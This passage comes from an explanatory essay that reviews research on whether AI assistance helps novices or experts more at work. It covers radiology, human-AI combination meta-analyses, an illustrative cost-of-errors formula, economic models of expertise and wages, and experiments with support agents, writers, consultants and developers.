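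Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined which of 140 radiologists from the same project gained from using AI. Years of practice, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI before did not predict who gained. Performing poorly without AI did not reliably predict it either.

Yu and colleagues also showed how easily a study can get this wrong. When they measured radiologists' skill and their gains from AI on the same X-rays, the weaker readers seemed to gain a lot because of the rebound effect described earlier. When they measured skill on one set of X-rays and gains on another, the pattern was no longer statistically significant.

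In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (November 2026), Martin reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists and added a measure of calibration. A person is well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, for example if they are right 90% of the time and, on average, about 90% sure. Radiologists gained more from AI if they were less accurate than others with the same calibration, or better calibrated than others with the same accuracy. A one-standard-deviation difference in accuracy corresponded to a difference of about 0.7 percentage points in the gain, and the same difference in calibration to about 0.5 points. These differences are small, but the average gain from AI was only about half a point, from 90.1% correct to 90.6%.

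Calibration is probably the closest thing in these data to Doctorow's discernment. A well-calibrated doctor can tell when their own first reading is likely to be wrong, which helps them decide when to rely on the AI. Equally accurate doctors can differ in calibration. But the calibration result loses statistical significance in several of Martin's alternative analyses, including the one limited to the largest group of radiologists.

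### When a person and an AI together beat both

Radiology could be unusual, so it helps to look at many kinds of task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

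On average, people working with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

When people alone outperformed the AI, combining the two beat either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI alone was stronger, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. They suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it.

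If that is right, the skill claim has some support, but a person needs to be better than the particular AI they are supervising. A professional who could correct a 2020 system may not be able to correct today's.

In October 2026, the same researchers published a repeat of the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, which AI agents had collected and coded under a protocol the researchers fixed in advance. As before, people with AI beat people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Adding AI improved people's results by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was stronger. This weakens the skill claim, because the advantage stronger people had in the 2024 analysis hasn't clearly carried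 over to generative AI.

People and AI can still complement each other if nobody has to judge the AI's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that doctors and AI models made from over 2,100 written case descriptions. Groups that pooled human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI models, because doctors and AI models make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out.

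### Splitting the work instead of checking it

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction, the cost of a radiologist's time and the mistakes radiologists make when they see its predictions. The best choice was usually the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely a radiologist assisted by the AI.

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the physician Eric Topol have turned this into a proposal. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes three ways to divide the job. The AI can prepare the case, for instance by summarising the patient's records, and leave the interpretation to the radiologist. The radiologist can interpret the image and leave the AI to draft the report. Or a hospital can let the AI clear the normal cases and send the rest to a radiologist.

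In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though the researchers warn that experiments with a division of labour may differ in other ways too. If the AI sorts the scans and a radiologist sees only those it flags, that should also ease the vigilance problem, because the radiologist is no longer waiting for a rare suspicious scan. But no person looks at the scans the AI has cleared, so the hospital has to decide in advance who is responsible for a missed tumour.

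Most hospitals that use AI still have a radiologist check it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. During the rollout, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled.

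The radiologists' falling rejection rate could mean that they were drifting into approving whatever the AI found, as Doctorow would expect, or that they had learned the AI was usually right. Patient mortality didn't change, which is mildly reassuring, though a modest rise in wrong diagnoses might not show up in deaths. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

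### Mistakes that anyone can check

X-rays are a hard case because a radiologist has no quick way to find out whether they or the AI is right. Many other AI outputs are quick to check. Anyone could have checked Doctorow's time-coded quotation by listening to the recording, and half an hour with a library catalogue would have been enough to find the invented books on Buscaglia's list. Being a better writer would not have helped Buscaglia, who either lacked the time to check or didn't take it.

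Checks that need no expertise can still be slow. Willison (2024) quotes an editor whose job was to make AI-written articles sound human. The editor described having to fact-check everything, because the AI's inventions were often small details in passing remarks, and found the work tedious and very poorly paid. An employer who budgets only for light editing will not get that kind of checking, however good the editor is.

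Some checking doesn't need a person. A company can keep a list of approved software libraries and have its systems reject any other name, which would have stopped "huggingface-cli" without anyone having to stay alert. (Checking that a library exists is not enough, since an attacker may have created it.) But to catch a subtle flaw in a program's logic, someone has to understand what the code should do in circumstances nobody has tried yet.

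In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Siyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave users of a business software product ten minutes to answer eight certification questions about it, with an AI assistant available. On the questions where they consulted the standard version of the assistant, novices scored 49%, intermediate users 56% and experts 68%. Even the experts got nearly a third of these questions wrong, and they may have scored higher because they already knew more answers, not because they were better at spotting the assistant's mistakes. The study had only 13 participants, who reported their own experience with the product. The researchers left three other experts out of the results because they never consulted the assistant.

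## Why might AI favour novices in one job and experts in another?

Beginners usually have more time to save by using AI than experts do, but they are also more likely to miss its mistakes. Which matters more depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm a missed mistake does. Economists have reached different answers about who gains from AI, partly because some of their models leave out missed mistakes.

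### The gain on a single task

Suppose a worker can do a task alone, or have an AI do it and check the result. The worker's gain from using the AI, in minutes per task, is

$$G = T - m - p \cdot d \cdot r - p \cdot (1-d) \cdot L$$

*T* is how long the task takes without AI, and *m* is how long it takes to write the prompt and check the output. The chance that the output is wrong is *p*. If it is wrong, the worker notices with probability *d* and spends *r* minutes repairing it. Otherwise the error goes through and causes a loss of *L* minutes. A wrong date in an internal memo might take up an hour of a colleague's time. A wrong clause in a signed contract might take up 25 hours of lawyers' time, or 1,500 minutes.

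In an invented example, the AI is wrong one time in five. An expert needs 60 minutes to do the task alone. With AI, the expert spends 20 minutes prompting and checking, notices 90% of the errors and repairs each in 30 minutes. A novice needs 180 minutes alone. With AI, the novice spends 30 minutes, notices 40% of the errors and takes 90 minutes over each repair. (Experienced radiologists also resisted more wrong suggestions than beginners did, though the size of the gap here is made up.)

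If a missed error wastes an hour, the expert gains 60 − 20 − 5.4 − 1.2 = 33.4 minutes, and the novice gains 180 − 30 − 7.2 − 7.2 = 135.6 minutes. The table varies the time lost to a missed error, and then the error rate.

| Chance the AI is wrong | Cost of a missed error (minutes) | Expert's gain (minutes) | Novice's gain (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 33.4 | 135.6 |
| 20% | 1,082 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
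| 20% | 1,500 | 4.6 | −37.2 |
| 2% | 1,500 | 36.5 | 131.3 |

The novice lets a wrong answer through on 12% of tasks and the expert on 2%, so each extra minute of damage from a wrong answer adds six times as much to the novice's expected loss. When a wrong answer does 1,082 minutes of damage, the novice's advantage disappears, and at 1,500 minutes the novice would do better without the AI. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the novice regains the advantage even at those stakes. AI therefore favours novices when stakes are low and its output is reliable, and experts when stakes are high and hidden errors are frequent.

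The same example shows both skill compression and skill amplification, depending on the stakes. Without AI, the novice takes 120 minutes longer than the expert. With AI, counting the time expected to be lost to errors, the gap shrinks to about 18 minutes at the lowest stakes and grows to about 162 at the highest. The expert saves a larger share of their time once a missed error means losing more than 650 minutes, but the novice still saves more minutes until that loss reaches 1,082.

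### If people also make mistakes without AI

The formula assumes that people working alone make no mistakes, which overstates how well beginners in particular do without AI. If *q* is the chance that unaided work contains an error nobody notices, using AI also avoids an expected loss of *q* × *L*, so the gain rises by that amount.

Suppose that, working alone, the novice makes such errors on 10% of tasks and the expert on 1%. With a 20% error rate and 1,500 minutes at stake, the novice's gain from AI rises from −37.2 to 112.8 minutes and the expert's from 4.6 to 19.6. The turning point, above which the expert gains more, rises from 1,082 minutes to 10,820. High stakes favour the expert only if AI adds more hidden errors to the novice's work than to the expert's, compared with what each would make alone.

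That seriously weakens the case for experts, though it may matter less in practice than in the arithmetic. Employers seldom let a beginner work unsupervised where errors are expensive, so the alternative to a novice with an AI is often a senior colleague doing the job. The comparison should use that colleague's time and error rate.

Two other simplifications favour the novice. The example assumes the AI makes errors equally often for both workers, but beginners may describe the task badly and get worse output. If the novice's output is wrong 30% of the time instead of 20%, the turning point falls from 1,082 minutes to 654. The example also assumes each worker has a fixed chance of noticing an error, but that chance depends on how long they have to look.

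The skill claim and the control claim are connected because an expert's gain depends partly on how much time the employer allows for checking. Suppose an employer gives the expert 5 minutes for prompting and checking instead of 20, and the expert notices only 40% of errors. If a missed error wastes an hour, the rushed expert gains 45.4 minutes, more than before. If it wastes 1,500 minutes, the expert loses 127.4, a worse result than the novice got with half an hour to check. A manager who counts finished tasks would see only the 55 minutes saved. The loss comes later, and may fall on a customer or whoever signed off on the work.

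### Knowing when to leave the AI alone

An AI's error rate also varies from task to task, often between tasks that look alike. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans compares the AI's knowledge to pylons holding up a bridge. The AI is reliable near a pylon and has to guess in between. In his model, the user's payoff falls as the expected error rises, and falls faster when more is at stake or checking is harder.

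If half the bridge's spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. A user who can't see the pylons can only accept or refuse the whole bridge, while one who can see them can use just the short spans, and so gain from an AI that would leave them worse off if they used it for everything.

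The same thing happens in the earlier example if the 20% error rate is an average over two equally common kinds of task, one with a 2% error rate and the other with 38%. At 1,500 minutes per missed error, using AI on everything still saves the expert 4.6 minutes per task on average, while the novice loses 37.2. If they use it only on the more reliable kind, the expert's average saving across all tasks rises to 18.2 minutes, and the novice's loss becomes a saving of 65.6.

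This ability is part of what Doctorow calls discernment. It is valuable here, especially to novices, who are less likely to have it. Gans finds that even a sophisticated user can be slow to learn where an AI is reliable if the tasks vary in many ways. An expert whose boss requires AI for everything is back at 4.6 minutes.

### Equaliser and amplifier

Tao An of Hawaii Pacific University offers the best-developed attempt to sort jobs into those where AI narrows gaps and those where it widens them. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier* (An, 2025) argues that the effect depends on how complex the task is. In the "equalizer zone", tasks are well defined, the AI's training data contain similar solutions, people can state what a good result looks like, and the stakes are low to moderate. AI can help people do competent work on these tasks but no better, so novices improve towards a level that experts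 have already reached.

Tasks in the "amplifier zone" are ambiguous and high-stakes, they need a new combination of ideas, and only experienced people can tell a good answer from a plausible bad one. An adds that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which the formula leaves out. An expert's corrections therefore improve the output, while a novice's mistaken corrections make it worse.

In An's invented example, a senior and a junior lawyer use the same AI on housing discrimination cases. They do equally well at formatting a complaint or fetching a cited case. But the junior lawyer copies the AI's template, while the senior lawyer sees that it argues intentional discrimination, although her jurisdiction favours arguments about discriminatory effects. She also spots an exemption that the AI missed.

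The evidence behind the framework is thin. Tao An drew on the published studies and on informal notes about 10 to 20 colleagues at a Beijing software company, and presents the result as hypotheses to test. The zones also group features that don't always occur together. Calculating a drug dose belongs in the equaliser zone because it is well defined and has an explicit right answer, but in the amplifier zone because the stakes are high. The formula has separate terms for these features. A dose has a high *L*, but a novice with a reference table and enough time might also have a high *d*.

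Complexity alone doesn't predict the experimental results very well either. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, but that studies disagree about who gains on complex ones, so the evidence supports only half of the framework. An also expects the amplifier effect to move to the next set of hard tasks as AI masters today's, but nobody can test this without first naming those tasks.

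*A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2025) presents a formal model that divides each skill into deciding what to do and carrying it out, and uses this division to explain why lower-skilled workers gain more from AI help. By this reasoning, the same tool could help a weak writer with good ideas a lot but do little for a fluent writer who has none.

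A study of university learning materials, *Verified, not generated* (2026), sorts past results by who had to judge the AI's output. Where AI narrowed gaps, it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or worked on tasks it did reliably well. Where it widened gaps or did harm, users had to decide for themselves what to accept. In the formula, an organisation that checks the AI's material in advance lowers *p* for everyone, so the worker's own ability to notice errors matters less.

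This is a problem for the control claim, even though that claim doesn't rest on output alone. Controlling a tool includes deciding which of its results to accept, and people without the knowledge to judge them seem to have decided badly.

### The workers in between

Autor (2024) argues in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that AI could help workers with some expertise. He starts from the idea that expertise pays well when it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median American controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380, because few people can do the controller's job. He argues that computers made information cheap and so made the people who decide what to do with it, such as doctors and lawyers, more valuable. AI could reverse this by enabling more people to make those decisions.

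Autor's model is the nurse practitioner, an American nurse with an additional master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors once did. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Electronic records helped, but he gives most of the credit to new training programmes, certification and changes in the law, which nurses won despite opposition from the doctors' lobby.

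Autor's argument assumes that AI advises and a person decides, that the person has enough training to cope when a job doesn't go as expected, and that the rules let them do the work. He uses himself as an example of someone without the training. If he replaced an old fuse box by following a YouTube video, he would sooner or later find that his box differed from the one in the video, and he would risk a shock or a fire. An electrician could use the same video safely. Autor doesn't expect AI to let untrained people do high-stakes work.

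The formula can produce this pattern. Take a third worker, between the novice and the expert in skill, who needs 120 minutes alone. With AI, this worker spends 25 minutes prompting and checking, notices 80% of the errors and repairs each in 45 minutes. If the AI makes an error 20% of the time and each missed error loses 1,500 minutes, this worker gains 27.8 minutes, while the expert gains 4.6 and the novice loses 37.2. But if the middle worker notices only 70% of errors, the gain becomes a loss of 1.3 minutes and the expert gains the most. Autor's hope therefore depends heavily on how well people with partial training catch mistakes.

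His more recent work is also more guarded about what happens to their pay. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) list five kinds of technological change, including "expertise-leveling". They conclude that only technology that creates new tasks for people is unambiguously good for workers, because it creates demand for new expertise instead of making existing expertise common.

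They imagine several AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose trade requires federal certification. One gives step-by-step instructions so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service a plane. Another studies the mechanic's photographs and test data, recommends further tests and fills in the paperwork, but still needs a trained mechanic. Both could save an airline money, but the first helps beginners and the second helps certified mechanics, so who benefits depends partly on which tool the airline buys.

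Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be useful as an assistant long before it can replace people, because it must be nearly flawless to replace them but not to assist them. They compare an AI assistant to a stethoscope, which helps a doctor without being infallible. But unlike a stethoscope, an AI proposes diagnoses that a doctor might wrongly accept, and the radiology experiments show how often people do.

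### Which part of the job the machine takes

A worker can get faster and still end up worse paid. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) model what happens to pay and employment when a machine takes over some of an occupation's tasks. Their two main assumptions are that a more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can, but not the reverse, and that each worker must be able to do all of the occupation's remaining tasks.

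In this model, who gains depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If it takes over the easier tasks, the remaining workers spend their time on the hard ones, so fewer people qualify and the experts who do are paid more. If it takes over the hardest tasks, more people qualify, so newcomers gain, but pay falls for those already in the job.

Computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States. Software did the accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their average hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation, while their numbers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. For inventory clerks, software did the pricing and tracking and left them the counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million. Neil Thompson,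 who co-wrote the study, gave MIT Sloan the more familiar example of satellite navigation, which made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets unnecessary and led to "lower wages, but many more drivers."

To test this across 303 occupations, they measured how expert each task was by the rarity and specialisation of the words in its official description. Occupations that came to need more expertise paid better, and those that came to need less paid worse. The evidence on employment is weaker. In their test using routine tasks, the effect became statistically significant only after they dropped four outlying occupations. They also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because productivity grew faster than demand for bookkeeping.

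The same task can be the hard part of one job and the easy part of another. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the examples of proofreading, which is a chore for a professor but a skill for an editorial assistant, and basic coding, which may be a chore for a senior engineer but a junior developer's main expertise. A chatbot that does the basic coding could therefore make the senior engineer more valuable and the junior developer less so, even if it helps the junior developer get more done.

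The framework also describes Doctorow's warehouses quite well. Autor and Thompson say Amazon's inventory systems took over the parts of the job that required thought, and quote an undercover worker from 2013 who said "we are machines, we are robots". They add that if robots now take over much of the physical work, the remaining jobs may become more technical, better paid and scarcer. The model can explain why a picker's pay might fall or rise, but it doesn't cover who sets the pace of work.

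The model fits generative AI less well, because in it a task disappears from the job once a machine does it, whereas someone still has to check a chatbot's draft. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each task two costs, one for automating it and one for verifying the result. Firms automate a task when the AI costs less than the worker's wage, but verification is worthwhile only if it costs less than someone will pay for safety. Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and a missed error in one of them can be very costly.

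### An AI that advises and an AI that does the work

Who benefits can depend on whether the AI only answers questions or also does jobs by itself. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares the two cases in a model economy where people differ only in knowledge. Someone with knowledge of 0.85 can solve 85% of the problems that come up at work. Less knowledgeable people become workers and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable "solvers", and each request takes some of the solver's time. Every copy of the AI has the same knowledge, and computing power is plentiful.

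A non-autonomous AI can only give advice, while an autonomous AI, like today's AI agents, can also do work itself. The table gives incomes calculated from the model's equations for a simple case in which knowledge is evenly spread across the population and answering a request takes half as long as doing a job. An income of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

| Person's knowledge | No AI | Autonomous AI with knowledge of 0.425 | Autonomous AI with knowledge of 0.85 | AI with knowledge of 0.85 that only advises |
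|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (knows least) | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 1 (knows most) | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

The AI that only advises helps the least knowledgeable people most, more than doubling their income. It can't do their jobs, and its advice is free because there is more computing power than anyone can use for advice. The most knowledgeable people lose income because they now compete with a free adviser.

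An autonomous AI benefits the most knowledgeable people most. Someone who can solve every problem can supervise about 13 copies of the stronger AI, since each copy gets stuck on only 15% of its problems. The weaker autonomous AI hurts the people who know least, because it competes with them for work and draws the best solvers away. The stronger one benefits both the people who know most and those who know least, but hurts people with about as much knowledge as the AI. Total output is higher with an autonomous AI than with one that only advises, so a government that restricted AI to advice would give up some output for more equality.

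Ide and Talamàs explain the conflicting evidence by distinguishing AI that gives advice from AI that does the work. The experiments in which novices gained most tested AI that gives advice, and the results may not carry over to the other kind. Most real products fall between the two, and AI agents have moved closer to doing the work themselves since Ide and Talamàs's model first appeared.

The model assumes that AI makes no hidden mistakes. The AI either solves a problem or visibly fails and asks for help, so *L* is zero and nobody has to check its answers. If it sometimes presented a wrong answer as right, experts would have to check its apparent successes as well as deal with its failures, and could supervise far fewer copies. The model also assumes there is more work than people and AI can do together. In an extension where there is more computing power than the available work requires,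 everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

The experts who gain most in the model have an odd job from Doctorow's perspective. Each firm gives its solver just enough workers to fill the solver's time, so an expert with 13 AI workers spends the whole day on problems the AI couldn't solve. In the model, this expert is better off because their income is higher. The model leaves out fatigue and the possibility that an employer decides the expert should be able to handle 20 AI workers.

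## Why did many studies find that novices gained most?

In the best-known experiments on AI at work, weaker or less experienced workers gained the most. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI mainly benefits people with the expertise to judge its output. The tools probably gave weaker workers competent answers to fairly common problems that stronger workers could already solve on their own. The AI also handled most of the tasks well, so users seldom needed to overrule it. On a task it handled badly, people who used it did worse than people who didn't.

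Most of the discussion concerns four studies. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed customer-support agents at a large American software company in *Generative AI at Work*. Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to professionals in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and several co-authors (2023) tested management consultants. Cui and colleagues ran trials with software developers at three companies, and *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026) summarises their results.

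| Study | Workers | AI tool | Measure of skill | Average effect | Weaker workers | Stronger workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents, 2020–21 | Chat assistant built on GPT-3 | Ranking on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Lowest fifth: 36% more | Top fifth: no significant change |
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals, early 2023 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Grade on one earlier task | 40% less time, 18% higher quality | Grades 1–2 points higher out of 7, about 10 minutes saved | Same grades, about 10 minutes saved |
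| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants, 2023 | GPT-4 | Score on an earlier task | Over 40% higher quality on tasks that suited the AI | Bottom half: 43% better | Top half: 17% better |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers | Coding assistant | Experience | 26% more tasks completed | Larger gains | Smaller gains |

### The best agents' habits, passed on

The support agents, most of whom worked in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses in online chats. Half the questions were about payroll, taxes or access to an account. A chat took about 40 minutes. The AI assistant read each conversation as it happened and suggested replies or relevant pages of the company's documentation. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

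Agents doing the same job got the tool at different times, though not at random. Two employees of the AI's developer ran every training session, the budget was tight, and managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting the service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare the change in each agent's results with the change among agents who didn't yet have the tool. Managers may have sent their better agents first, which would exaggerate the gain. But when the researchers used the date on which anyone in an agent's team first got access, which is less open to that bias, the gains didn't shrink. A randomised pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results.

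With the tool, agents went from resolving about 2.0 issues an hour to 2.3 on average. They finished each chat about four minutes sooner and handled more chats at once, with no significant change in the share of problems they solved. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 issues an hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. (The often-quoted gains of 14% on average and 34% for novices come from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' first draft.) New agents who had the tool from the start resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate other new agents took eight to ten months to reach.

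Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the tool passed on the practices of the best agents. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers. After it arrived, the weaker agents' messages changed more than the stronger agents' did, and the average similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The researchers treat this evidence as only suggestive, since the customers' questions could have changed too.

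The differences between types of problem fit the same explanation. The assistant shortened chats by about 10% for the most routine questions, 14% for moderately rare ones and 11% for the rarest. Even new agents know how to handle routine requests such as password resets. On a less common problem, such as deducting child support from an employee's wages, the tool usually had many more examples to draw on than the agent did. On the rarest problems, the tool also had few examples, and it offered no suggestion when it had too little information.

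If this explanation is right, the tool mostly offered the best agents their own methods. They sped up very little, solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and left customers slightly less satisfied. They may have accepted adequate suggestions where they would once have written something better. As the months passed, their use of suggestions grew as quickly as weaker agents' did. They may have been happy to trade a little quality for less effort. But if experts' discernment includes knowing when a tool isn't helping, these agents showed little sign of it.

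The expertise in this case still came from skilled people. It reached the novices through the software, so they could benefit without having it themselves.

### Professionals who pasted

Noy and Zhang recruited marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first task, the researchers had a randomly chosen half sign up for ChatGPT and allowed them to use it on the second. The others signed up for an unrelated program, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

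Without ChatGPT, participants who scored one point higher on the first task scored about 0.41 points higher on the second, on average. With ChatGPT, that difference fell to 0.14 points. The averages and slopes imply that someone who scored 2 on the first task could expect about 3.1 on the second without ChatGPT and 4.3 with it, while someone who scored 6 could expect about 4.8 without it and 4.9 with it.

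Those numbers also show the rebound that makes skill hard to measure. Even without AI, the low scorer improves by about a point and the high scorer drops by more than one. A study that only compared grades before and after would have credited ChatGPT with the low scorer's full 2.3-point improvement, when the tool was responsible for about 1.2 points of it.

Grades converged because most people submitted nearly the same kind of text. Of the participants with access to ChatGPT, 33% said they submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they edited it, but they worked only about three minutes on average after pasting it in. Longer editing didn't bring higher grades, and users scored no better on average than ChatGPT's raw output. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this behavior "passive pasting" and suspect that it explains many of the gains for novices on simple tasks.

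This skill compression is real, since a client receives a better press release. But the weaker writer contributes little to the improvement, and Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their result may be as consistent with AI replacing writers as with AI helping them. The grades also leave out the time saved on the task, which was about ten minutes for strong and weak writers alike.

### The jagged frontier

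The researchers gave GPT-4 to a random selection of consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In one set of tasks, the consultants developed ideas and marketing for a new shoe. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. Another task was to decide which of a company's brands deserved investment. The answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with easily overlooked details in interview notes, and the AI tended to get it wrong. Consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

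Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this pattern the "jagged technological frontier". The frontier separates tasks that an AI can do well from those it can't, and it is jagged because two tasks that look equally difficult to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Gans's bridge model uses pylons to represent the same problem.

The 19-point loss supports one part of the skill claim, because it shows how much depends on the user's judgement when the AI is wrong. But the participants were highly trained professionals doing the kind of analysis their clients pay for, and their training did not stop the AI from misleading many of them.

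Management researchers' use of "centaur" to mean a worker who divides a job with the AI also comes from this study. Other consultants who used the AI well, whom the researchers called cyborgs, worked with it throughout. For instance, they would start a sentence, let the AI finish it, then correct the result and ask for more. Someone Doctorow would call a reverse centaur could work in either style.

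*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a research review, reports a similar split. People working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone at making judgements and decisions, but better at creating content. The press releases, the shoe ideas and much of a support chat are content, which may be one reason the famous studies found such large gains.

### Developers at three companies

Cui and colleagues ran experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large, unnamed company. Each company gave a randomly chosen group of developers a coding assistant that suggested the next lines as they typed. Developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers gained more and were more likely to use it.

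This is the only one of the four studies that covers skilled technical work over a long period in ordinary jobs, so it is stronger evidence against the skill claim than an online writing test. But its estimate is imprecise. The standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the true average gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Differences between junior and senior developers are even harder to estimate. The researchers also measured output by counting finished code changes, which doesn't capture whether someone later had to repair them.

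### What newer studies found

All of this evidence predates today's models. The support agents used a tool built on GPT-3 about two years before ChatGPT came out, and Noy and Zhang's participants used GPT-3.5. According to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), the consultant study appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and reached a journal only in March 2026. By then, newer models had long overtaken GPT-4, which the consultants used. In each study, a person remained in charge of the task while the AI suggested text or code, so none of them tested AI agents that carry out a whole job.

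The closest replication, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used a somewhat newer model. It covered support agents at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. In early 2024, Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 agents an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. All 5,940 had been in the job for less than a year. As in the American study, agents with the assistant could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

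Access to the tool raised the average customer rating by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but the effect varied widely. The researchers sorted the agents into fifths by their ratings in the previous month.

| Agents, by earlier customer ratings | Share of chats in which they used the AI | Effect of access on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | – | +0.19 |
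| Middle fifth | – | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | – | No significant effect |
| Top fifth | 18.3% | −0.28 |

The top agents' customers were also slightly more likely to return with the same problem within three days. This is a stronger form of the American study's result, which showed only small losses of quality among the best agents.

Ni and colleagues suspect the tool disrupted how the best agents worked. Agents at Taobao handle two or three chats at once. Top agents who used the AI spent more time in other chats, often starting on another customer's problem, and replied more slowly to the customer they had left. More of those customers got back in touch within ten minutes. The researchers say the data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

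Ni and colleagues also checked whether the best agents were better at judging the AI. Every group used a suggestion somewhat more often when its diagnosis matched the category the agent eventually recorded. The difference was 4.2 percentage points for the top fifth of agents and 3.4 for the lowest fifth. They conclude that the top agents were no better at spotting the AI's errors. But even the top agents had only months of experience, so the comparison is weak evidence about veterans.

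With the tool, agents worked faster and customers gave higher ratings, but just as many customers came back with the same problem. Alibaba's rules on refunds and exchanges hadn't changed, so better-worded replies couldn't offer customers anything more.

Another 2026 experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps*, measured skill by education. Both groups gained from generative AI, but less-educated participants gained more. The researchers attribute this to the AI's help in working out an answer and writing it up, which less-educated participants found harder to do alone.

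Not every recent trial found that the weaker group gained most. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had participants study a technical subject on their own, some with a language model and some with traditional materials. The model raised the average score, but neither grades nor earlier knowledge of the subject predicted who gained. Skill at using the AI did, which the researchers define as drawing out useful answers, filtering them and checking them. People who were good at this gained a lot, while those who were bad at it gained little or even did worse.

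That skill sounds like Doctorow's discernment, but he says discernment comes from experience in the trade. If people can be good at checking AI answers in a subject they barely know, the main difference may not be between novices and experts. The participants stood in for people early in their careers, so the experiment doesn't show how veterans would have compared.

### Who counted as a novice

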